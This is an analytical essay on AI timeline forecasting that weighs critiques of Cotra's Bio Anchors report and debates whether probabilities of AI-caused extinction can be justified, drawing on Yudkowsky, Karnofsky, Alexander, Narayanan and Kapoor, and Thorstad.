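The claim that everyone already has a model is weaker than it sounds. Karnofsky bases his version on theorems in decision theory, which show roughly that people whose choices avoid certain inconsistencies act as if they had assigned probabilities and values to the outcomes. But he adds that real people are probably inconsistent in these ways all the time. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a response to his essay, points out that a theory of how ideally rational agents behave does not straightforwardly imply that the rest of us should state probabilities. Person A, who said "about 20 years", may never have had a gap of 6 orders of magnitude in mind. If asked for the gap, A would then have to invent it, and the resulting model would be a new belief that may be worse than the old one.

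An explicit estimate may be worse because some knowledge is hard to put into a model. In Karnofsky's example, an organisation wants to give one employee two bosses and has listed good reasons for it. An observer who knows that successful organisations rarely work this way may expect trouble without being able to say what kind. Karnofsky thinks that he and others have sometimes given such views too little weight. Lifland tries to account for this sort of knowledge with a manual correction for undiscovered mistakes.

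The cancer example doesn't settle the matter, because everyone agrees on the formula and the doctor has to guess only one input. In Bio Anchors, people dispute the formula, and many of the inputs are guesses. Alexander told his commenters that made-up numbers are worth using when they would be less wrong than intuition. Nobody has measured how wrong either is for forecasts of transformative AI.

The historical record gives advocates some support. The AI Futures Project's "best guess" is that extrapolating trends has worked better than intuition alone. It points to Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who used the growth of computing power around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Astral Codex Ten says current predictions range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so their dates are still plausible. But Moravec used much the same method and predicted 2010, and three forecasters are too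 few to show that the method works. Karnofsky himself says there is little evidence so far for the practice of stating probabilities.

The case that explicit numbers make assumptions visible is stronger, although people who state their assumptions are at a disadvantage in debate. A letter printed in *How statistics is used to crush scientific dissent* (2019) describes the same problem among statisticians. Readers can question the many assumptions stated in a Bayesian analysis, but it is hard to argue with a method whose users call it "model free" and say it guarantees unbiased results. It is similarly hard to argue with a pundit who says only that human-level AI is decades away.

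So the argument works well against critics who reject Cotra's inputs and then offer their own date without any inputs, but much less well against those who say nobody knows enough to give a date.

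## The case that compute models launder intuition

Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody knows enough to give a date for human-level AI, though he does not doubt that it is coming or that it is dangerous. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he admits that he behaves like someone who expects it well before 2050. But he has never tried to work out a median year, because he fears that any probability he put into words would be worse than the intuition behind it.

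He and other critics who take AI risk seriously make four complaints about Bio Anchors. They say that the computation in a brain has no known connection with the computation AI will need, that averaging several such estimates does not fix them, that one or two inputs determine the answer, and that institutions tend to receive answers they find comfortable. A reader can accept some of these complaints and reject others.

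### From the retina to 2010

Yudkowsky makes his attack in an invented conversation with Moravec, which he opens by questioning how Moravec arrived at 2010 as the date for strong AI. Moravec had scaled up from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in 2010. One did so in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec replies that even an error of three orders of magnitude would move his date by only ten years.

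Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. The compute needed falls as knowledge grows, and AI arrives when the rising supply of compute is enough to meet that need. Moravec had a graph of only the available compute, which isn't enough to determine the date.

He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true, and someone estimates that the minimum is now 200 and that the cleverest person alive has an IQ of 190. The ten-point gap would close in 15 years. But the 200 is made up, so the 15-year estimate is worthless even if the law is true. Persons A and B had the same problem with their gap.

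Cotra filled that gap with figures from biology. Yudkowsky objects that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. People recognize that this comparison is absurd because they know something about how cells and chips use energy. He thinks comparing computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how brains and future AI systems use it.

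He gives reasons to expect a large difference. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain recognizes a face in about a hundred sequential steps and compensates by running enormous numbers of neurons at once. A chip can run billions of steps in sequence. Some tasks that need few operations when done in sequence need very many when done in parallel, so a well-designed mind might need far fewer operations than a brain.

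AI research methods have also changed in ways forecasters did not foresee. In 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it without first using a vast amount of compute to train it. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because researchers had no standard way to improve a single model by using much more compute. A careful forecaster in 1988 would have had no reason to include training compute, the main quantity in Bio Anchors. Yudkowsky expects a similar change before human-level AI, after which Cotra's inputs may not describe anything in the system that succeeds.

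Karnofsky disagreed with much of this. He said he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more energy and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's energy use. He thinks compute has roughly this record. He also would not bet on a new approach replacing neural networks by 2040, since neural networks had already produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs. A commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* added that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few, so compute was the natural input to model most carefully.

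These replies give good reason to think that more compute leads to better AI, which supports forecasts that track the growth of compute. They give much less reason to think that AI becomes transformative when it reaches the brain's total compute. The main evidence for that is the rough match between AI systems and animals with comparable brains, which Cotra and Karnofsky both judged by eye.

### How errors multiply

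A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replying to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, examined when guessing works. Its main example is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that combines guesses for several factors.

The author estimates the number of car dealerships in the United States. If 300 million people each buy a car every five years, dealers make 60 million sales a year. At two hours each, these sales take 120 million hours. A salesperson works 2,000 hours a year, so the country needs 60,000 salespeople, and with ten to a dealership there should be 6,000 dealerships. The author gives the true number of dealerships as 60,000.

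If the errors in the factors are independent, some make the answer too high and others make it too low, so they partly cancel. The typical error then grows with the square root of the number of factors. For five factors, each off by about 2x:

typical error = 2^√5 ≈ 4.7 times

If all five errors went in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Something like this seems to have happened with the dealerships. The author's chatbot suggested that a dealership has three to five salespeople, that a sale takes four to six hours, and that staff are not always busy. Each correction raises the estimate, which becomes 37,500 with four salespeople and five hours per sale.

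The arithmetic changes when one factor is much worse than the others:

| Errors in the five factors | Typical error in the result |
|---|---|
| All five off by 2x | 4.7x |
| Four off by 2x, one by 10x | 15x |
| Four off by 2x, one by 1,000x | 1,150x |
| Four exactly right, one off by 1,000x | 1,000x |
| Four off by 2x, one unrelated to reality | No limit |

The third and fourth rows show that a researcher could spend years perfecting four of the good factors and reduce the error only from 1,150x to 1,000x. The author thinks Bio Anchors belongs in the last row.

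Moravec's defence suggests that even a large error in the estimate of compute needed may move the forecast date by only a few years. As long as Cotra's trends in prices, budgets and algorithms all continue, developers close the gap between the compute they have and the compute they need by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a thousandfold error moves the date by seven or eight years. This helps only if there is reason to believe the error is no larger than that. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, which praises the report as the most useful its author had seen, points out that Cotra's combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, a range that would take developers more than 50 years to cross at that rate. The comment expresses doubt that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

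### Averaging the anchors

Cotra used several anchors because she did not trust any one of them. Averaging works well when people measure the same thing in different ways. For example, a charity can estimate the effect of malaria nets from population studies, and also by multiplying the number of nets in use by the cases each one prevents. If it had five independent estimates, each off by about 2x, averaging them on a logarithmic scale would typically reduce the error to 1.4x.

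The anchors are rival accounts of what AI requires. Averaging them makes sense if the right account is probably on the list and the forecaster has some basis for the weights. If all the anchors share a mistake, the average contains it too. Yudkowsky writes that "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you", and he thinks the anchors' shared mistake is the assumption that biology can reveal the compute needed.

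The LessWrong reply treats the report's inclusion of the evolution anchor as a reason to distrust the process that produced the other anchors. Its author says that nematode worms contribute more than 90% of the evolution anchor's computation. Alexander found the calculation impressive, but the reply's author thought it obvious that the amount of thinking done by worms has no bearing on how humans evolved.

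Alexander had already answered this objection in the retrospective. He argued that the evolution anchor hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and the middle one alone gives almost the same date. The simplified copy of Cotra's model supports him, since putting all 90 points of weight on the medium horizon moves the median only from 2048 to 2047.

The author answers with a deliberately exaggerated comparison, in which an economist forecasts growth of 2.5% from a range that includes a 10% chance that Christ returns and abolishes work and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and share their technology. The two extremes cancel out, but a prime minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. The comparison is unfair to Cotra in one respect, because she gave the evolution anchor a low weight and argued that engineers could probably do better than evolution.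 But if the outer anchors make no difference to the date, they also give it no extra support. The date then depends on a brain-sized network and on Cotra's guess that useful feedback takes hours or days.

### The inputs that decide the result

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors is in effect an elaborate way of restating an assumption about Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chips to become cheaper and more powerful. In the model, the chance of transformative AI within about a century was 34% with no further improvement in hardware, 52% with roughly three orders of magnitude of improvement, and 78% with roughly seven. In the simplified copy, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 similarly falls from 80% to 32% if the price of compute stays at its 2025 level.

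Cotra's husband, who disclosed the connection, defended the report in a comment. He wrote that anyone should expect an increase of about six percentage points per order of magnitude from a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude. He thought that physics and past trends limited how wrong the hardware assumption could be, and that uncertainty about training mattered far more. Forecasts for nearer dates also depend less on hardware. In the simplified copy, freezing the price of compute lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 23% to 15%.

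He was also correcting a misreading. Another critic had repeated nostalgebraist's figures but thought that only a sixfold increase in compute had raised the chance from 34% to 52%, which would be strange. The actual increase was about 860-fold (144 times 6). The critic corrected the post after a reader pointed this out. Critics could hardly have had this argument, or settled it, about a forecast made by intuition.

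Yudkowsky tested a different input, Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two or three years, by applying it to the past. If it had held since 2006, researchers using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI result of 2021 with around fifty times as much compute. They should also have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. He found this unbelievable, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character insists that its model fits the past well, but in place of an explanation, Yudkowsky writes only that he cannot predict what they will say.

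A steady rate of halving could still be a fair average of slow years and sudden jumps. Forecasters would then have to estimate how often the jumps come, which Yudkowsky thinks they cannot do. He calls such inputs "tunable", meaning that forecasters can choose a value that gives a reasonable-looking date without contradicting the evidence.

The complaint that a few inputs decide the result is largely correct, both for hardware over the long run and for the horizon length, which made the difference between 2037 and 2066 in the earlier test. But heavy dependence on one input need not be hidden, and Cotra named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty. The model launders intuition only if readers don't notice this dependence. Yudkowsky worries about such readers, because he thinks that caveats and alternative calculations probably give a long report more authority.

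### Thirty years away

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date. He cited a rule, which he credited to Charles Platt, that people always forecast strong AI to be thirty years away. Cotra wrote in 2020, and her overall median was 2050, thirty years later.

Karnofsky replied that Platt's rule is less exact than it sounds. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15. A reader fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it gave more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. The line came close to Platt's rule only after he removed every forecast of a date after 2100. Karnofsky added that if his own expectations were right, "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades, so there was nothing wrong with agreeing with earlier forecasters.

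In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject with an old story about a retired engineer called back by a company to fix a machine. He makes a chalk mark on one plate, and the younger engineers find the fault underneath. When the company questions his $500 bill, he itemizes it as $5 for the chalk mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. Yudkowsky compares a 169-page report with graphs and equations to the $5 chalk mark, since any bureaucracy can order one. He also thinks the bureaucracy will tend to assign the report to someone who sincerely reaches a conclusion that does not shock it.

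A commenter on Alexander's retrospective put this more precisely, saying that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, perhaps she would have adjusted something else and still arrived at a respectable date. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty, and noted that she listed about five reasons when she later moved her forecast earlier, so several of the model's inputs could have moved. Alexander replied that he had looked into this and now believed it less, because the study she relied on for algorithmic progress was the only one available.

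Neither of them could show what Cotra would have done with different data, and the commenter admitted that the suspicion is worryingly hard to disprove. Karnofsky also objected to the portrayal of the report as an official document that Open Philanthropy promoted, since it was released only as a draft. Astral Codex Ten notes that the organisation described it as informal. The charge of comfortable conclusions is therefore a plausible account of how institutions behave, but there is little direct evidence for it in this case.

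Another commenter described refusing to give an employer a number. In 2015, the commenter was writing a market report that was supposed to forecast sales of carbon-fibre car parts in 2025, but reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than a factor of a thousand. The commenter explained this to the company and in the report's introduction, and replaced the forecast with a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond. Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy should have drawn a similar conclusion about Bio Anchors and thrown the model out.

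### A bound instead of a date

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky explains that he values Bio Anchors for bounding the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. He argues that if a very wasteful method of building it would work, then once developers can afford that method, they can use it or anything cheaper they have discovered in the meantime. The year the method becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper bound, by which transformative AI will probably have arrived. New discoveries make the real date earlier, so Yudkowsky's point about changing methods doesn't weaken the bound.

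Cotra had made the same argument in her report, but she expected other obstacles to roughly cancel it out, so readers were right to take 2050 as her best guess.

Yudkowsky answers that the bound assumes the wasteful method works at all. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he suspects that if someone enlarged GPT-3's exact design to Cotra's brain-sized scale and trained it by the methods of the time, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. In that case no amount of money would make it transformative, and we would learn almost nothing from the year when someone could afford it.

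The evolution anchor may not avoid this difficulty, even though evolution did produce intelligence. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that evolution also needed an environment for its animals. Cotra counted the computation in their nervous systems but left out the computation needed to simulate that environment, which she acknowledged would be much greater than that needed to store text or run a simple video game. Lin raises a different problem in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin*. An artificial evolution has to search a set of possible designs, and nobody knows how to describe a set that contains a successful design and is small enough to search efficiently. If either objection is right, as much compute as evolution used may not be enough.

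Yudkowsky's own position was not entirely consistent. He had said both that Cotra's dates were predictably too late and that they gave no upper bound on when AI would arrive. In his dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy tells him to choose between these claims, and he concedes that the objection is partly fair. He then separates them, saying that the method provides very little information about when AI will arrive and that he believes for other reasons that its dates are too late.

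Karnofsky rejected Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-3, though he agreed that its exact design would not be enough. He thought something close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades of further work. The two men therefore disagree about whether neural networks of roughly the current kind would become transformative with enough compute. Cotra's model takes the answer as an input, so neither can use its output to convince the other.

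How useful the bound is depends on what the reader already believes. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away, but accepts that large neural networks would probably work, has good reason to move that forecast much earlier. The bound adds nothing for someone who already expects human-level AI by 2035, since it only says that it will probably come by 2050. Karnofsky likewise regards the report as useful mainly against the common feeling that AI is nowhere close, and does not think it gives people with shorter timelines a reason to change their minds.

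### Checking the chalk mark

Yudkowsky recommends relying on a trained sense of which assumptions tend to fail. For example, he would not be surprised to learn that slow chemical changes inside neurons do more computing than people thought, but he dismisses the idea that the brain is already close to the most efficient possible design. Humbali, an opponent he invented to make bad arguments, asks how Yudkowsky can tell the difference when he might be wrong about both. Yudkowsky answers that he has learned it from his own mistakes and those of others. In 2026 he added that people usually pass on such knowledge through apprenticeship, and that a report is the wrong form for it.

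Such knowledge surely exists, but Humbali's question is reasonable for an outsider to ask. In the story of the engineer, the young engineers unscrew the plate and find the fault, so within the hour everyone knows that the chalk mark was in the right place. Someone's trained sense of when AI will arrive can be tested only once, when it arrives. Until then, an outsider has trouble telling whether that person has real knowledge or is only confident.

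As a partial test, Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who really knows something about timing should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. His own record on dates is poor, which he admits. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic estimate for self-improving AI was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He says that he has corrected the mistakes he knew about and that his present argument should be judged on its own merits. That is fair, but it means a newcomer can't rely much on his record when judging the argument.

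Readers could evaluate his claims more easily when he stated them exactly. He wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, and used this as evidence that AI could work with much less computation than a brain uses. Some readers who knew the subject disputed the figure and others defended his broader conclusion, but all of them could see which step was in dispute. His guess about GPT-3 was also specific enough to test against later systems. Readers couldn't examine the trained intuition behind both claims in the same way, and could only decide whether to trust him.

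## The case that AI risk probabilities have no sound basis

Yudkowsky asks readers to trust an intuition that he refuses to turn into a number. Many others give a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable, often called their p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor think the number adds nothing, because readers still have only the forecaster's word for it. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

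Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that present estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify public policy, and they accept that this could change. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies, and they largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event.

### Three ways to justify a probability

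A forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic by appealing to similar past events, a theory that implies the probability, or their own judgment. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and they can tolerate a 20% change in the estimate if they use a different set of records. Similar cases are harder to find in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will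 build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths from AI so far would not help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few for a reliable trend, and that the trend would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

Alexander, who does give a probability, shows that the choice of past cases can easily determine the estimate. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he notes that there have been about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has appeared and wiped out its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

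In one story, Sherlock Holmes deduces that the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Asteroid risk is the closest real case of deducing a probability. Besides the record of small impacts, scientists have data from nuclear weapons tests, which help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance from which to deduce the risk from AI. Even if forecasters correctly estimated the compute AI needs, they would not know whether people would lose control of it.

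The remaining possible basis for these probabilities is forecasters' judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the forecasters gave and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Forecasters also have to allow for mistakes in their own reasoning, as Lifland did when he moved his dates later. That adjustment is a guess too, because a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong.

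Researchers who take the danger seriously concede part of this argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of possible harms from AI, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and hold that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. That rule is too strict, since it would have stopped engineers from estimating the chance that the first moon landing would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor take the more defensible view that similarity to past events is a matter of degree. They argue that human extinction from AI is less like any past event than even Tetlock's hardest cases are.

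### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can support an estimate of extinction risk that the forecaster cannot explain. They argue that someone who is good at predicting elections may have no skill at predicting extinction, and that a track record gives little evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events.

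F is the better forecaster, but only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and G loses very little on each of those. One common measure is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. On this measure G's average disadvantage is about 0.000025 per event, while luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1. To detect the difference, an evaluator needs roughly:

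events needed ≈ variance ÷ gap² = 0.1 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 160 million

Narayanan and Kapoor put the number on the order of a hundred million, and at a trillion for the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias.

This is too strong, because it assumes that F and G forecast different events. People in a tournament usually answer the same questions. If F and G do too, their scores differ only on the rare events, and most of the luck cancels out. F then has a 95% chance of scoring higher under either rule after about 100,000 questions. Only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't affect the difference in scores, so an evaluator who asked only about rare events would need about 1,000 questions. But nobody can ask 1,000 questions about human extinction, so the objection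 that skill may not carry over still stands.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a source of inflation, but 0.5% is that person's actual probability. The problem is that a single number doesn't show how far apart the two figures they are considering are.

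*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to see who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about forecasts of milestones, if the question is clear and important. They accepted Metaculus's 96% forecast for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

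### What a government may ask people to accept

A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, unlike a bettor giving odds on a horse race, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. The companies and researchers who would lose from the ban could fairly ask why they should make this sacrifice for a speculative risk. Because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction, Narayanan and Kapoor examine why estimates might be too high and set aside why they might be too low.

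A supporter of restrictions could apply the same principle to permitting AI development. If AI development might kill people who never agreed to it, a government that permits it is also relying on a disputed belief, that the risk is small enough. Forecasts cannot settle which side has to prove its case, because that depends on whether one sees a developer as exercising a freedom or as imposing a danger on others.

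Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should not also do well if the risk is high. The challenge is fair, because they hold other people's claims about the risk to a stricter standard than their own claim about restrictions. *AI as Normal Technology*, their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades, and this forecast needs the same kind of support as forecasts of risk.

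### The objection to numerical beliefs

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, reject expressing any belief as a probability. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg argues that Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, take statistical methods that work in economics and computer science and wrongly apply them to the creation of knowledge. On this view, a p(doom) of 10% is a poor conjecture because neither extinction nor survival would refute it.

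In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, Shapira debated both men from the Bayesian side. The Popperians argued that probability is a poor tool for reasoning about the future because it is chaotic and unpredictable. A reader replied that this depends on how far ahead one looks. Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* makes a different argument, about decisions. Anyone who chooses by weighing outcomes by their probabilities must first decide which options to consider and which probabilities and values to use, and can never start if those decisions require the same method.

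*Probabilities Without Measurements*, also by Masrani, quotes the familiar reply that people act on such beliefs anyway, such as when deciding whether to pack an umbrella. A commenter on *Re Longtermism A Response to the EA Forum Part 2* would give up numerical beliefs but not numerical bets, because a person still has to decide how much to risk for a given gain.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. A government that looks only at expected costs and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%. So a government that declines to state a number still has to make the decision. But rejecting the rule implies only an upper limit on the risk, and only if the government accepts the other figures. The government might also reject the rule for violating someone's rights. And a probability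 worked out backwards from a decision can't justify that decision.

### Manufactured probabilities

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that precise probabilities are often useful but objects to how some people who worry about existential risk obtain them. When critics ask for evidence of a dramatic claim about the long-term future, such as that existential risk is high now but will soon become tiny and stay tiny for a million years, its defenders may reply that even a 1% chance would be enough, since 1% of an enormous value is still enormous. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) calls for "extensive argument rather than manufactured probabilities".

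He invents a rival claim, the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such stories, and at most a hundred mutually exclusive stories can each have a 1% chance, so we need an argument before giving any one of them even 1%.

Thorstad applies a similar test to total risk. In the podcast interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, he says that his own estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe within a century, if he had to give one, would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower than the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six. When researchers examined asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, they found little risk of extinction, and most of the remaining estimate came from the dangers that are hardest to study, such as future AI. He thinks each failed prediction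 of doom should make us doubt the rest. Ruling out asteroids would make AI a likelier cause of extinction only if we already knew that something would destroy humanity this century, and we don't know that.

This argument works against anyone who singles out AI by ruling out other risks. It is weaker against Carlsmith's premise-by-premise estimate, which starts from what advanced AI might do, because the rarity of asteroid impacts is little evidence about how AI might behave.

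Averaging forecasts can also produce a probability that seems worth taking seriously when only one forecaster gave a high number. If nine people say one in a million and a tenth person says 10%, the average is about 1%. But the median is still one in a million, and the tournament figures above are medians.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticizes, replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible, so Thorstad cannot treat his own priors as correct until someone argues him out of them. Chappell also holds that refusing to give any probability in effect gives the danger zero weight. Thorstad concedes in the interview that by "extraordinary" he means implausible, and that the dispute is then about priors. His demand for argument is still reasonable, but it also applies to very low probabilities.

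### From "uncertain" to "fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels and nobody can foresee those of AI, so "we should take the plunge". Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, in which someone concludes that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain.

He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and that would not be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not make the risk small, since some are more likely than others and the list could always be longer. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen* concluded that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*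 (2025) suggests that more drastic steps may be needed because leading experts disagree so widely.

Alexander's own use of numbers is less convincing. He says a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. But someone equally ignorant about three outcomes, only one of which can happen, can't give 50% to each. He puts the probability of extinction from AI at 33%, and in the post he supports it only by saying he has thought about the question a lot.

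Narayanan and Kapoor say that the estimates are unreliable but never infer from this that AI is safe, so they do not commit the fallacy. They come closer to it when they tell governments to reject restrictions, because that advice requires some view of how the dangers compare.

### Ranges of probabilities

In the interview, Thorstad says that when uncertainty is great, many philosophers favour representing a belief by an interval or a set of probabilities rather than a single probability. He says that people who plan 50 or 100 years ahead for governments and oil companies often go further, and compare scenarios without giving them probabilities or look for decisions that work tolerably well in all of them.

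Suppose an official puts the risk of the $100 trillion disaster between 0.01% and 10%. A policy that halves the risk is then worth between $5 billion and $5 trillion. The policy is worth doing at either end of the range if it costs $1 billion, and at neither end if it costs $10 trillion. If it costs $500 billion, the answer depends on where in the range the risk falls, so the official has to decide on other grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this, except that they give special weight to the case where the risk is negligible.

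Giving a range is more honest than giving a single guess, but the ends of the range also need reasons, and people can disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about a single guess. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* argues that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, but a commenter replied that the starting probability for any particular decade should be far below 1%. New evidence may not narrow the range. If an observation is twice as likely when disaster is coming as when it isn't, 0.01% becomes 0.02% and 10% becomes 18%, so the official is more worried but hardly less uncertain.

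### Whether the objection reaches conditional models

Some models give no probability of disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four component probabilities, notes that apparently nobody has asked experts to estimate them, and does not predict the total. Instead, it works out how much a planner would pay to remove the risk in each of several illustrative scenarios. Similarly, the division that persons A and B used gives only the number of years that follow from a chosen gap and growth factor.

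The objection to unfounded probabilities doesn't apply to such a calculation. Critics can still say that the formula leaves something out, and a Popperian should welcome that criticism because a stated formula is easier to refute than a degree of belief. A conditional model can also include the policy under discussion. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor observed that it is unclear what assumptions p(doom) includes about human efforts to prevent disaster, because companies try to make AI controllable as part of ordinary product development. A modeller can state one assumption about those efforts, change it and compare the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise suggests that researchers who cannot estimate the final probability can still ask which assumptions matter and which measures help under a range of conditions.

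The objection also applies to probabilities assigned to the inputs. Cotra's 30% for the medium horizon is a subjective probability, so her 2052 estimate depends on the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But within a few years anyone could compare her inputs for chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic progress with what had happened.

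## Whether the errors in Bio Anchors could be found and corrected

In February 2026 Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, compared the inputs to Bio Anchors with what had happened since 2020. According to Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the report had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. By 2026 many forecasters thought the median was roughly twenty years too late. Alexander concluded that most of the inputs had held up and that a bad estimate of algorithmic progress had spoiled the forecast. Because transformative AI has not arrived, he could check the forecast date only against current opinion.

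### Budgets, prices and training time

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and her conservative figure was $300 million. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* took the midpoint, $650 million. The superforecasters' figure was $35 million. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch estimated that training it had cost $400 million. By that estimate, the superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of more than ten, while Cotra's $1 billion forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5.

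Cotra got the trend in the price of compute about right but the starting point wrong. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she reported that a dollar in 2020 had already bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. An error in the starting point has a limited effect. If effective compute grows 2.5x a year, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by two and a half years, however far off that date is, whereas an error in the growth rate gets worse every year.

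Cotra left out the length of training runs. A developer who trains for longer gets more computation out of the same chips. In 2025, John Crox put newer data into Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors and noticed that Epoch's figures were not quite consistent. Each year, spending had grown 2.6x and hardware had become 1.35x more cost-effective, which implies that training compute grew 3.5x, but Epoch's figure was 4.6x. Longer runs may explain part of the difference.

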